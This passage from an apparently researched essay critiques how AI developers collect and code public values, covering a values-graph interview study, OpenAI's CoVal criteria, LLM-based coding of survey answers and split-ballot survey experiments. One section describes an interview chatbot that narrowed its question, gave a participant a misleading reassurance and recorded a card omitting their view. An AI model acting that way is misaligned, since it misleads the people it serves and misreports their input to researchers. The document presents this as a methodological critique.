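The stories are the weakest part of the method. The researchers had GPT-4 make each change look like a plausible gain in wisdom, so participants who answered "yes" could have been responding to the value or to the storytelling. The researchers acknowledge this risk and suggest using real stories from users' conversations instead. A simpler check would be to write every story in both directions and show each version to half of the participants. If they also judged a parent wiser for giving up curiosity for discipline, the arrow between those values would mean very little. There were also few votes, since 500 people judging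 three stories each gives 1,500 votes, or at most 15 on average for each of the 100 arrows.

The interviewer may also influence people. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) report in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* that short exchanges can change the values an interview like this one is meant to record.

### Results from 500 Americans

The sample matched the US population by age, sex and political affiliation, and the median participant took 15 minutes. Afterwards, 89.1% felt well represented by the process. The researchers also ran two Polis votes with 300 people each, and their own method scored higher on every relevant question about trust and representation. These results are encouraging, but talking about themselves for 15 minutes may make people feel better represented regardless of how their answers are used.

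The researchers showed participants their own value next to one that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% agreed that their value had ended up in a fair position. An appendix describes what seems to be the same figure as the share who endorsed the winning value ahead of their own. That is a stronger claim, because someone can accept their value's position as fair and still prefer it to the winner.

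Klingefjord and colleagues also hoped the graph would bring out expertise without anyone choosing the experts. They found 60 conversations in which the participant had had an abortion or considered one. The most common value among them was "Informed Autonomy", at 22%, or about 13 people. As more participants voted, this value rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly in a simple count of votes. This result matches the researchers' hope, but it covers only one value on one question.

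The researchers also tested whether cards apply beyond the question that produced them. From a mixture of cards, participants picked the values they thought wise for their own question. They chose 38.2% of the cards written for that question and 38.3% of those written for the other two. The researchers conclude that the cards generalise well. But a card that suits abortion advice and a question about weapons equally well may be vague, and the researchers had criticised Collective Constitutional AI for vagueness.

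A commenter in the forum thread *New paper on aligning AI with human values* asked whether the researchers had data on how the results change when the process changes. That is the right question for any such method, and the paper doesn't answer it. It describes only one definition, one set of interview strategies and one rule for merging cards.

The trial also did not include training a model. In 2024 the researchers were already fine-tuning one on a larger graph, and a proposal on the funding website Manifund allowed four to six months for a dataset, a model and a paper. At the end of 2025, Edelman and colleagues, who include all three researchers from the trial, still described structured approaches to values as "mostly theoretical", with few implementations. They use the 2024 trial as their main worked example.

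### Rules that serve no further good

Some moral views fit badly on a card that lists what a person pays attention to. A duty to keep a promise can hold even when breaking it would do more good. People may obey an authority because of who gave the order, and a believer may think that a sacred rule must not be weighed against anything else. Asking such people what good thing the rule enables assumes that it has a further purpose, and someone who believes that God gave the rule may disagree.

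The paper includes a full transcript of an interview with a participant like this. When asked about the Christian girl, the participant wrote that abortion is murder and quoted "Thou shalt not kill". The chatbot asked about their own experiences and feelings, and they described once thinking they were pregnant. The chatbot then produced a card called "Religious Adherence", under which ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card included feelings of loyalty and blessing, which the participant had not mentioned. The software may have matched them with somebody else's card.

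The participant agreed with the card, but only for Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. The chatbot replied that the card wouldn't guide interactions with all users and asked whether the participant was now satisfied. They said no, and it then asked them to think only about their own interactions with ChatGPT. They answered "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the chatbot thanked them for submitting their value.

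The card leaves out both the commandment and the condition. Participants were supposed to be able to edit a card until they were satisfied, but this chatbot narrowed its question instead. Its reassurance was also misleading, because the researchers meant the graph to guide a model's answers to anyone in a similar situation. The participant's card landed in a part of the graph where the winning value was "Faith-anchored personal growth", which stresses a personal relationship with faith and the individual's conscience. Someone who thinks the commandment binds people regardless of their conscience would not recognise this as a wiser version of their view. Here the coding omission happened during the interview itself, and researchers could still recover the lost view from the transcript.

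The format also treats the two sides of the abortion debate differently. In their own comparison of rules and values, the researchers restate "pro-choice" as encouraging the person to make their own choice without imposing any other agenda, which most pro-choice people would probably accept. They restate "Follow the word of the religious leader" as helping the person find people with more wisdom and life experience who can give them perspective. This drops the duty to obey, since someone who asks for perspective remains free to ignore it.

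Klingefjord and colleagues reply that many such conflicts are illusory. People may adopt an ideology because of something they value, such as hearing out the powerless, or because of peer pressure, and the interview is meant to find the value if there is one. They also report that people whose first answers were more ideological felt just as well represented by the values they submitted and voted for.

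This is decent evidence that most participants didn't feel tricked, but weaker evidence that nothing was lost. The participant in the transcript could sincerely say religious adherence mattered to them and still object to the card. The measure of ideology also has a problem. A language model rated each first answer, and its instructions treated "strong normative judgments about the lives of others" as a sign of ideology. Any duty that applies to everybody involves such a judgment, so a sincere moral rule could get the same rating as a borrowed slogan.

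Edelman and colleagues handle duties better by treating norms, such as keeping promises, separately from values. They suggest recognising a norm by whether a community accepts it, whether it helps people cooperate, or whether it came from a legitimate process. A study could therefore use one format for values and another for norms. The format for norms would at least record a commandment, though as a community's rule and not as God's.

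A developer may have good reasons to leave out the participant's view. For a chatbot with users of many faiths, supporting each user's own religion is more workable than telling all of them to follow the Bible. But the developer should then list the view as excluded in the results and explain why, instead of counting the participant as a supporter of a card they had objected to.

### Criteria for one answer at a time

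OpenAI uses a format that accepts rules as people write them. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected criteria, short statements of what a good answer to one prompt should do or avoid. A religious participant could write that the answer should call abortion a sin, and no interviewer would ask what the rule is for. Each criterion is also easier to apply than a principle such as "be fair" because it is written for a specific prompt.

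The criteria come from a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries, first reported in OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). For each of up to 20 prompts, participants ranked four answers written by language models. They then rated six pre-written criteria from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this), and could write and rate their own. Other participants never saw these additions, so only the person who wrote each one rated it.

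OpenAI had already shaped the subject matter by then. Language models wrote the prompts from 12 parts of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. These parts covered topics that people could reasonably see as subjective, including fairness, empathy, expressing uncertainty, erotica and political manipulation. None of the 12 titles mentions children, privacy or the environment, although "Stay in bounds" is broad enough to cover some of these. A model wrote the answers by first generating different views of the ideal response, then writing an answer for each. A view the model didn't generate could enter the data only through what a participant wrote.

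Language-model classifiers then removed additions that ignored the instructions, were unclear or irrelevant, contradicted themselves, or were too subjective to apply. This left about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts. Each prompt had an average of 15.4 criteria from 16.7 participants. The pre-written criteria didn't cover everything people wanted. If everyone saw the same six for a prompt, participants wrote about nine of the 15 that remained.

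### How CoVal weighs a criterion

The full dataset, CoVal-full, keeps all of these criteria, including those that conflict. To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues add up the weights of the criteria it satisfies and divide by the highest score an answer could achieve:

weight = mean rating × (number of raters)^(1/4)

The fourth root gives more weight to criteria that more people rated, but the advantage grows slowly. Having 16 raters instead of one doubles a criterion's weight, because 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. The criteria below are invented.

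| Criterion | Raters | Mean rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-written, widely liked | 16 | 8 | 16 |
| Pre-written, mildly liked | 16 | 4 | 8 |
| Pre-written, half rate it +8 and half −8 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| Written by a participant | 1 | 8 | 8 |

At equal ratings, a pre-written criterion with 16 raters gets twice the weight of one that a participant added. But the number of raters measures how many people saw a criterion, not how many care about it. Nobody asked the 16 raters about the participant's criterion. If all of them would have given it an 8, its weight should have been 16.

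In other ways the rule helps participants' additions. Weights proportional to the number of raters would have put them at a 16-to-1 disadvantage. Nobody can vote an addition down, and people probably rate their own ideas highly. Repetition also gives an idea more weight, because CoVal-full doesn't merge similar criteria. If two people separately write the same idea and each rate it 8, the two entries together weigh as much as the widely liked pre-written one. For a question about universal basic income, four of the 13 published criteria are differently worded requests for evidence or examples from places that have tried it.

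The third row of the table may matter more for contested values. A criterion that splits people evenly has no effect on the score, just like one that nobody cares about. CoVal-full still contains these divisive criteria, but someone who reads only the scores wouldn't know that people disagree about them.

CoVal-core is a shorter version made for easier use. A language model, with human review, rewrites all the criteria to describe what to do, merges redundant ones, and keeps at most four highly rated criteria that don't conflict for each prompt. About 95% of prompts end up with four.

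This cap removes some religious and moral content. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, CoVal-full has criteria for including relevant Islamic context and for avoiding religious commentary unless the user wants it. CoVal-core has neither, but it has one for using simple analogies. In another prompt, a manager asks how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. CoVal-full has a criterion for making a clear moral objection. The CoVal-core criteria cover giving legal warnings, challenging sexist stereotypes, making the business case for women leaders and not encouraging men-only advertisements, so an answer could get full marks without saying that the discrimination is wrong.

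Anyone can find these losses because OpenAI released both versions. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that CoVal-core often reflects the dominant views among their participants, and they invite others to try different ways of combining the ratings. A critic who dislikes a criterion can remove it and see whether the ranking of models changes. Outsiders can't do this with Anthropic's 81,000 interviews because the transcripts aren't public.

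Even a clear criterion needs interpretation. When a parent asked for help talking to their child about "our beliefs on being gay", one core criterion was to affirm that same-sex relationships are as legitimate as heterosexual ones. In the published scores, GPT-5-Chat met this criterion. But the model told the parent to respect others and left a blank for the family's own belief, and it is hard to find a sentence in its answer that affirms this legitimacy.

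### What the validation can detect

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project. Each person ranked three answers to a prompt: the top answer from the original survey, a rewrite of it that included up to three of the collected criteria, and a rewrite meant only to be clearer and more helpful.

When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's average ranking better, putting pairs of answers in the same order as the group 75% of the time with CoVal-full and 76% with CoVal-core. This would be expected if people differ in taste, because averaging cancels out some of their differences. The scores therefore contain information about what people like, including people who had no part in writing the criteria.

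The rankings can't show that no criterion is missing. All three answers come from the same original, so they probably share many of its strengths and faults. If many participants wanted simpler English but all three answers were equally hard to read, the rankings wouldn't reveal it. One rewrite also added criteria that were already on the list, so the test mainly shows whether people like answers that meet more of the listed criteria.

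CoVal-core reduces about 15 criteria per prompt to four, yet its predictions were just as good as those of the longer version. Because dropping or merging 11 criteria barely affected the test results, the test is unlikely to reveal that a criterion was missing from the start.

The scores matched the group's order on only 61% of pairs with CoVal-full and 58% with CoVal-core in the original survey, which offered more varied answers. Hitzig and colleagues caution against comparing these figures directly with the later ones. Prediction errors can be a sign of a missing value, but they can also come from disagreement among participants or a poor way of combining their ratings.

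They also warn that pre-written criteria may anchor people's answers or fail to bring out concerns specific to a prompt. Someone who has just rated six criteria about balance and evidence is likely to think of a seventh on the same topics. OpenAI could measure this by asking a random half of participants to write their own criteria before seeing any others.

### What changed in the Model Spec

OpenAI originally ran the survey to check its Model Spec against public opinion. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The model had learned from human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training rather than from the Spec. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

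Researchers and a language model turned these disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review. For example, it clarified that its models may write political content for a broad or unspecified audience. It rejected political content tailored to individuals because of the risk of mass manipulation, and it put off allowing erotica for consenting adults, though participants had supported both.

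Participants had judged single answers without being asked to weigh such risks, so OpenAI had some reason not to follow their judgments automatically. But it didn't show them the final proposals, and it acknowledges that its interpretation may not match what they meant. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* listed public feedback among the regular sources of changes, but staff from across the company still approve the final text.

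## Treat every codebook as an interpretation

Many qualitative researchers think that nobody can sort answers about values without interpreting them. For example, Anthropic listed a Korean user's wish to support their parents under "financial independence". A scholar of Confucian ethics might call the same wish filial duty, and a labour economist might read it as a complaint about pensions. All three can quote the user's words as evidence, and those words don't rule out any of the three readings.

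If these researchers are right, a longer list or a better algorithm won't produce neutral categories. Psychologists chose the values on a fixed list, engineers write the instructions for a clustering system, and moderators decide which statements people can vote on. Researchers can still do good work if they state their standpoint, show how they got from the answers to the categories, and defend their interpretation against alternatives, so that readers know what they can dispute.

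The interpretation behind a code also affects what a developer does next. Complaints about a chatbot's refusals could go under "excessive restrictions" or "attempts to avoid safeguards", and a developer might loosen the chatbot's restrictions in response to the first label but tighten them in response to the second.

### Nurses' jokes and causes of death

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications that people use at work, including those for diseases, nursing, and race under apartheid. They write that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable and ask people to treat the choice of categories as an ethical one.

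In their account, an ideal classification follows consistent principles, gives each thing exactly one place, and covers everything. None of the working systems they examined met these conditions. Lists of AI values fall short in the same ways. VISPA's pool mixes motives with religious ideas and faults. The PRISM coder put requests to admit uncertainty under two codes, and requests for brevity had no code of their own.

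One of their cases concerns nurses, whose work was largely missing from hospital records. One nurse complained that hospitals had "thrown in" nurses with the cost of the room. Researchers at the University of Iowa responded with the Nursing Interventions Classification. They drafted a list of things nurses do, checked it through surveys and focus groups, and published 336 interventions in 26 classes. Nurses then tried the categories at work and proposed more than 50 additions.

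The list of nursing tasks includes mood management and humour as well as epidural pain relief. Including humour lets the records show that a nurse spent ten minutes calming a frightened patient with jokes, but somebody has to decide whether sarcasm counts. Bowker and Star warn that making work visible makes it easier to monitor, and that hospitals could use the list to take supposedly unskilled tasks away from nurses.

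Codes for values carry a similar risk. A code for warmth can help a developer notice the people who want a warm chatbot, but the developer can also start training models to score well on warmth, which may not be what those people meant.

Bowker and Star closely examine residual categories. In the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death, "not elsewhere classified" appears throughout but never as a top-level category. This keeps uncertainty local, so it doesn't distort the figures for any one disease too much. The system can record a death that a family blames on spirit possession, but only as a "non-existent disease".

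A codebook for AI values could borrow the first idea and have "other, about truth" and "other, about privacy" as well as a general "other". Readers could then see which parts of the codebook fit the answers badly, although they would have to add up the "other" counts to find the total. The counts would still need explaining, because things end up in residual categories for many reasons, as Star points out in *Residual Categories* (2010). Fifteen answers under "other" could come from 15 people with the same unlisted value, or from 15 people the coder couldn't understand.

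### How reflexive thematic analysis works

The psychologists Virginia Braun and Victoria Clarke developed a procedure for this kind of interpretation, now called reflexive thematic analysis. "Reflexive" means that researchers examine how their own background and assumptions affect their reading. In *Doing Reflexive Thematic Analysis*, Joy, Braun and Clarke put the researcher's subjectivity at the core of the method and say that acknowledging it is vital.

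The method has six phases, and analysts move back and forth between them. The invented examples below show how an analyst might read the PRISM answers about how human a chatbot should sound.

| Phase | What the analyst does | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation | Reads all the answers repeatedly and notes first reactions | Notes their own irritation with chatty software |
| Coding | Labels every passage that bears on the question | "Say you're a machine"; "no fake feelings"; "talk like a friend" |
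| Generating initial themes | Groups codes that seem to share a meaning | Combines the first two codes into a wish for honesty about what the AI is |
| Developing and reviewing themes | Checks the themes against the coded passages and all the answers | Finds people who want a friendly tone and also want reminders that it is software |
| Refining, defining and naming themes | Writes down what each theme claims and where it stops | "Be friendly, but don't let me forget what you are" |
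| Writing up | Chooses quotes and argues for the reading | Discusses whether irritation with chatty software affected the result |

In *Approaches to thematic analysis*, Braun and Clarke (2023) distinguish topic summaries from themes built on shared meaning. PRISM's code for human simulation is closer to a topic summary. It covers both requests for a human-like model and objections to one, which share a topic but not a view. The theme in the table is a claim that readers can dispute, and it could group people whom the code puts on opposite sides.

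Braun and Clarke object when researchers write that themes "emerged", because a theme is a claim the analyst makes. One of their 2006 criteria, reproduced in *A 15-Point Checklist Criteria for Good Thematic Analysis Process*, is that researchers present themselves as active in the analysis. A company that says five values emerged from its data omits that people decided there were five.

Grounded theory, which the sociologists Barney Glaser and Anselm Strauss introduced in 1967, also starts from the data rather than a fixed list. Researchers usually use it to explain a process, and they collect more data as their explanation develops. Reflexive thematic analysis can work with a finished dataset such as PRISM and doesn't have to produce a theory. Glaser and Strauss wrote that categories emerge from data, but many later grounded theorists agree with Braun and Clarke that researchers construct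 them.

Smart and colleagues' account of how they revised their coding scheme shows how useful such frankness can be. They assumed that papers about value alignment would engage with human values, so their first draft didn't ask whether a paper defined values. They added that question after a first round of reading, which allowed them to report how few of the papers define values.

But disclosure can become a formality. The team that completed the 15-point checklist answered "Yes" to the item about active researchers and noted that they had "made sense" of the data through thorough discussion. Readers can't tell from this answer what the researchers had assumed or disagreed about.

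### Whether coders need to agree

Braun and Clarke don't use agreement between coders as a test of quality, as they discuss in the University of Auckland's *Answers to frequently asked questions*. If a reading depends on the reader, two people may agree only because they have learned to read alike. A second analyst who sees something different may improve the analysis. Researchers who need high agreement may also prefer shallow codes, since two people will agree more easily on whether an answer mentions privacy than on why privacy matters to the respondent.

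Content analysts, who count what texts contain, disagree. Klaus Krippendorff, who wrote a standard textbook on the method, wants others to be able to replicate an analysis. If a second coder with the same instructions gets very different counts, readers can't tell whether the first counts describe the answers or the first coder's habits. He recommends relying on codes that reach 0.8 on alpha, his measure of agreement between coders, corrected for chance, and drawing only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.8. The PRISM coders' 0.49 on kappa, a similar measure, would fall well short of both thresholds.

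Krippendorff considers agreement necessary but not sufficient. The coders who lacked a code for religious practice left 15 answers in "other", which made the gap visible, but a codebook can also hide a gap completely. In another invented example, two coders sort 20 answers and agree on every one, putting eight under accuracy, seven under safety and five under politeness. Three of the safety answers are from parents who don't want a chatbot telling their children what to believe. Both coders followed a rule that anything about children belongs under safety. Kappa is 1 and nothing is left in "other", but the codebook has no code for parents' authority over how they raise their children.

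Suppose the researchers now add that code. One coder applies it to all three answers, while the other applies it to two and leaves the third under safety. Kappa falls to 0.93, even though the codebook has improved.

Low agreement also needs interpreting. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) separates mistakes, such as misunderstanding the instructions, from differences in how people read a text. Kappa counts both as disagreement. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) recommend measuring agreement with a chance-corrected score and then discussing the disagreements to refine the concept. Those discussions would help to distinguish mistakes from differences in reading.

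How much agreement between coders matters depends on what the researchers publish. Researchers who publish a percentage are claiming that a certain share of answers fit a definition, and having a second person code the same answers is a fair test of that claim. A theme is an interpretation, so it makes more sense to ask whether the quotes support it and whether another interpretation fits them better. AI companies mostly publish percentages, so they can't reasonably use Braun and Clarke's argument to skip the agreement test.

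### Conclusions that change with the model

When a language model does the coding, nobody can state its standpoint as a human analyst can state their own. Desai and colleagues examined all 50 tasks in which papers in eight leading journals used a language model to measure a social concept. In 29 of them, the researchers described the concept in the prompt with only a word or short phrase. In one prompt, they asked whether a post was offensive without saying what "offensive" meant. Human coders may at least share a discipline's understanding of such a word, but no one can trace a model's understanding to a particular person or tradition.

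In *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), Baumann, Röttger and colleagues measured how often this leads researchers to the wrong conclusion. They had 18 models repeat 37 coding tasks from published social science, which produced 13 million labels. One task, sorting open survey answers into 48 political issues, closely resembles coding what people want from AI. The team then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, once with human labels and once with each model's labels.

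A conclusion counted as wrong if the model's labels produced a difference that the human labels didn't show, or if they missed or reversed a difference that the human labels did show. The average error rate was about 31% for the best models and 50% for the smallest. Choosing conclusions at random would have given 62.5%. The rate varied by task, from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for some models on political ideology and similar subjects. Labelling values is probably more like labelling ideology than detecting humour.

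"LLM hacking" means drawing wrong conclusions because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether intentionally or not. Someone could have deliberately produced a false positive for 94% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed by choosing among the models and prompts tested. With only the seven best models, the figure was still 70%.

These models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are well out of date, so today's error rates may be lower. The measure also penalizes borderline results heavily, because changing a few labels can make a finding gain or lose statistical significance. Baumann and colleagues found no link between human agreement on a task and the risk of wrong conclusions, but they had removed items on which the human coders disagreed and treated the remaining labels as correct. Their finding is therefore at most weak support for Braun and Clarke, because it leaves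 out many of the answers for which agreement matters most.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) use a simulation to show why accuracy alone doesn't protect a comparison between groups. Three coders read medical notes to find out whether a drug causes a side effect. The true effect is 1.0 on the scale of the statistical model.

| Coder | Accuracy | Mistakes | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
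| A | 85.0% | Random | 0.62 |
| B | 93.6% | Misses more cases among people who took the drug | 0.37 |
| C | 93.8% | Misses more cases among people who did not | 1.43 |

Coder A makes the most mistakes but comes closest to the truth. The same could happen in a survey about AI. A model that often misses older people's politely phrased requests for privacy could have high overall accuracy and still produce a badly wrong estimate of the difference between age groups.

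Yang and Wang also had eight models recode the data from two published studies. In a trial of a literacy programme with 5,494 children, human graders' scores had shown an effect of 0.44 on the children's writing. The models' scores showed effects from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model that agreed most closely with the human graders showed a fairly modest effect. In a study of economic news on Russian state television, two of the eight models reversed the main finding, that the channel tended to connect Russian officials with good news.

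The wording of the prompt can matter too. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), a Mistral model labelled 37.1% of texts as opposing abortion when the prompt emphasised safety, and 53.9% when it asked the model to reason step by step. Human coders had put the share at 67.5%. Baumann and colleagues found that prompt style accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in errors, but they looked only at whether a prompt contained examples and how detailed it was, so the two results are compatible.

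*What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) treats this as a problem of "inter-prompt reliability", or whether labels stay the same when someone rewords a prompt without changing its meaning. Any company that codes survey answers with a model could easily check this by running five versions of the prompt with two models, then publish the range for each value alongside the main figure.

### Errors that depend on who is speaking

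Models may also misread some groups more often than others. Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) tested this in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, with 2,407 interviews in which Rohingya refugees and local residents in Bangladesh talked about their hopes for their eldest child. Sociologists read some of the transcripts, developed 25 codes, and coded 789 interviews by hand.

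The codes show how much interpretation this work involves. The researchers used a philosopher's account of aspiration to separate ambitions, which are concrete goals such as becoming a doctor, from aspirations, which are less tangible goals such as living with dignity. Yet their definition of religious aspirations includes becoming an Islamic scholar, which seems as concrete as becoming a doctor. Readers can raise this objection because the definitions are public.

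Ashwin and colleagues gave three models detailed instructions and examples for 19 of the codes. They scored the results with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a coder misses cases or adds false ones. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, averaged 0.41, and two versions of Llama 2 scored below 0.3. Small models trained on the sociologists' coding averaged 0.54. ChatGPT was correct about 91% of the time, but that figure is flattering because most codes apply to few answers, so a coder can usually be correct by leaving them out.

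ChatGPT also found secular aspirations about three times as often as religious ones, while the sociologists found them about 1.2 times as often. Someone who relied on ChatGPT's figures would have greatly underestimated the relative importance of religion to these parents.

The researchers then checked whether the errors depended on characteristics such as refugee status, sex, education and income. They found evidence of this for only one of the 19 codes with the small models, but for many codes with the language models. For instance, the sociologists' coding showed that refugees expressed low educational ambitions for their children more often than local residents did, but ChatGPT's coding showed no such difference.

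Ashwin and colleagues expected these problems to continue as models improved. That was a guess, and their tests can't show how a 2026 model would do. They reached the same conclusion in the 2025 journal version, but the interviews remain an unusually hard case because they concern a small population that rarely appears in training data.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) compares a model's labels with those of human coders from different demographic groups, and its results are more reassuring. In two of three datasets, the model's error rate didn't differ significantly between the groups. In the third, it disagreed with Black coders 38% of the time and with coders from other ethnic groups 23% to 30% of the time. These figures measure how closely the model matches each group of coders, so they can't be used to judge whether it misreads some speakers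 more than others.

Information about the speaker can also affect the labels. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) found that prestige cues shifted a model's ratings by 12 to 13 points, and recommends hiding identities unless the code requires them. A company coding people's answers about AI could remove names, job titles and countries before the model reads the answers, then add those details back to compare groups.

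### What 84% agreement tests

Developers usually validate a model's coding by comparing it with people's. For a 2025 study, Anthropic had Claude sort emotional conversations into six categories, such as coaching, companionship and romantic roleplay. According to the *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025), three people labelled 11 conversations, discussed their differences, and then independently labelled a total of 100. They agreed with Claude 84.3% of the time on the type of conversation, 89.8% on whether Claude had pushed back against the user, and 93.9% on whether the user mainly wanted a piece of content written.

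These figures are good evidence that Claude applied the definitions much as the raters did, but Anthropic didn't correct them for chance. If Claude pushed back in only one conversation in ten, a coder who always answered "no" would score 90%. The conversations also came from users who had sent feedback or reported bugs, so they may differ from ordinary conversations.

The comparison can't show whether the six categories were the right ones. After two pilot studies, Anthropic merged psychotherapy and counselling because they overlapped so much. Merging them was probably sensible and must have made agreement easier to reach. But readers can no longer tell from the published categories how often people use Claude in place of clinical treatment.

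Anthropic ran a separate check for gaps, which is more than most researchers do. Claude classified each of 116,015 conversations as emotionally significant or not, without using the six categories. Of those it classified as significant, 86% fitted at least one category. Anthropic examined the remaining 14% and found many requests for medical information, dream interpretation and poetry analysis, which it had excluded on purpose. Claude made both judgements, so this check can't reveal kinds of conversation that Claude fails to classify as emotional.

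Desai and colleagues call agreement with an accepted measurement "convergent validity" and coverage of everything a concept includes "content validity". Researchers tested convergent validity in more than three-quarters of the 50 tasks but rarely tested content validity, the test that could reveal a missing value.

### Large datasets and comparable figures

The main practical objection to reflexive analysis is that it doesn't scale. One person would need years to read all of Anthropic's interviews once, and the method requires repeated reading. Two teams would also produce different themes, so a developer comparing results from two surveys couldn't tell whether the public had changed or only the analysts.

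Ashwin and colleagues offer a good reply to the first half of this objection. Their sociologists interpreted 789 interviews, and the small models extended that coding to the rest. The resulting comparisons between groups were close to those from the sociologists' coding alone, with smaller margins of error. But experts still had to code a third of the interviews, and all the interviews came from one district of Bangladesh. In a survey of 159 countries, the amount of careful reading needed would probably depend more on the variety of participants than on the number of answers.

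To compare surveys over time, researchers can interpret first and standardise afterwards, much as the Iowa researchers did with nursing. After arguing over the categories, they can publish the definitions and use them unchanged in the next survey. If they also keep the old answers, a later team can apply its own codebook to both surveys. Some reflexive analysts would say that fixing the codebook loses what makes their method valuable, but new readers could still challenge the codebook.

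A small sample of careful human coding can also protect against some false findings. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels used alone gave false positives about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when researchers added model labels without correcting for the model's errors. But a sample that small misses real differences, and rare values may not appear in it.

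## Do the wording and the listed options change which values appear?

A codebook can only sort the answers people give, and those answers depend partly on the question. Survey researchers studied this long before chatbots existed, mostly with split-ballot experiments. They randomly divide a sample in two, give each half a different version of a question, and compare the results. Because the split is random, a large difference between the halves almost certainly comes from the question.

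In *Comment on David Moore's “What Single Polls and Their Marginals Tell Us”*, Schuman (2012), a sociologist who ran hundreds of split-ballot experiments, rejects two ways of reading polls. What he calls "survey fundamentalism" is accepting the published numbers as a literal picture of public opinion. "Survey cynicism" is the belief that polls are worthless because clever wording can produce any result.

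A researcher can check what people say about their hourly pay against their employer's records, but there is no such record for opinions or values. Kalton and Schuman (1982) therefore warn in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a split ballot on opinions usually shows only whether the wording matters, not which wording is best.

### What people want from a job

Kalton and Schuman report the results of an experiment on work values that Schuman and Stanley Presser published in 1979. Schuman and Presser asked some people an open question, "What would you most prefer in a job?", and asked others to pick one of five options on a card.

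| Option on the card | Picked it from the card | Gave a similar open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment | 59.1% | 21.3% |
| Chances for advancement | 17.2% | 1.8% |
| High income | 12.4% | Almost the same |
| No danger of being fired | 7.2% | Almost the same |
| Short hours, lots of free time | 3.0% | Somewhat fewer |

Of the people given the card, 99% picked one of its five options, but nearly 60% of the open answers fitted none of them. In the open answers, many people wanted to like their job (17.0%), to have pleasant or enjoyable work (15.4%), or to have good working conditions (14.9%). A researcher who used only the card would have reported that most people want important work, without knowing that these answers were missing.

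Accomplishment and advancement together gained 53 percentage points when people saw the card. Some of that change is probably due to the labels on the card. Someone who would have said "I want to enjoy it" may have picked accomplishment as the closest option available. The researchers would then report a different value, even though the person's values may not have changed.

Schuman and Presser thought the card was badly made, so they wrote a new list based on the open answers and ran two more experiments. Running an open pilot study before writing a list is good practice, but here the new options still covered only 58% of open answers, and the open and closed versions still gave different shares for the categories they had in common.

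The format also changed comparisons between groups. With the original card, men were more likely than women to choose pay and advancement, but the open answers showed no such difference. In the later experiments, better-educated people were less likely to choose job security from the list, but the open answers again showed no clear pattern. Kalton and Schuman consider it often reasonable, but not always true, to assume as analysts often do that wording changes the totals but not the differences between groups. The differences by education, region and sex in the PRISM answers could therefore change with a different question.

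### Values that appear once somebody lists them

Schuman and Presser found an even larger gap when they asked what best prepares children for life. When "to think for themselves" was on a list of answers, 61.5% chose it, but only 4.6% mentioned it without a list, according to *Other problems with polls*, part of an online psychology textbook. A codebook made from the open answers would have treated independent thinking as a minor value, even though it was the most popular choice on the list.

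Schuman and Jacqueline Scott tested in 1987 how much a list of options could influence people's answers. They asked respondents to name the most important problem facing the country and offered four problems that almost nobody named in answer to an open question: energy shortages, the quality of public schools, legal abortion and pollution. They told respondents that they could name a different problem, but a majority picked one of the four.

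*Question and Questionnaire Design* (Krosnick and Presser, 2009) cites this experiment as evidence that adding an "other" option to a list generally doesn't work, because people tend to keep to the listed choices. A survey designer who finds almost no answers under "other" has therefore learned very little, since respondents with an unlisted value may have settled for a listed one.

The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, ran a similar comparison after the 2008 presidential election. It asked 744 voters to name, in their own words, the one issue that had mattered most to their vote, and asked another 756 the same question with a list of five issues. The figures below come from its *November 2008 Re-Interview Survey Final Topline* (2008).

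| Issue | Chosen from the list | Named without a list |
|---|---|---|
| The economy | 58% | 38% |
| The war in Iraq | 10% | 6% |
| Health care | 8% | 4% |
| Terrorism | 8% | 7% |
| Energy | 6% | 1% |
| Taxes | Not listed | 6% |
| Abortion | Not listed | 4% |

With samples of this size, chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about five points on the economy. Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions* gives 35% for the open version, instead of the 38% in the topline. The topline figure may be higher because it counts every issue a voter mentioned and includes jobs with the economy.

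Voters who heard the list could name something else, but only 8% did. In the open version, 43% named an issue that wasn't on the list. As many people mentioned taxes as mentioned Iraq, but a reader who saw only the list results wouldn't know that taxes had come up.

The economy came first in both versions, so wording doesn't change everything. After the 2004 election, Pew found that George W. Bush's voters cited "moral values" more than any other issue, whether or not they saw a list. Mystery Pollster (2004), a blog about polling, quotes Pew's finding that 44% of those who chose moral values from the list were thinking of social issues such as abortion and gay marriage. Others meant the candidates' personal qualities, or religion and values in general. A listed option can therefore hide the same kind of disagreement as the code "truthful" did in PRISM.

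### Why a list changes the answers

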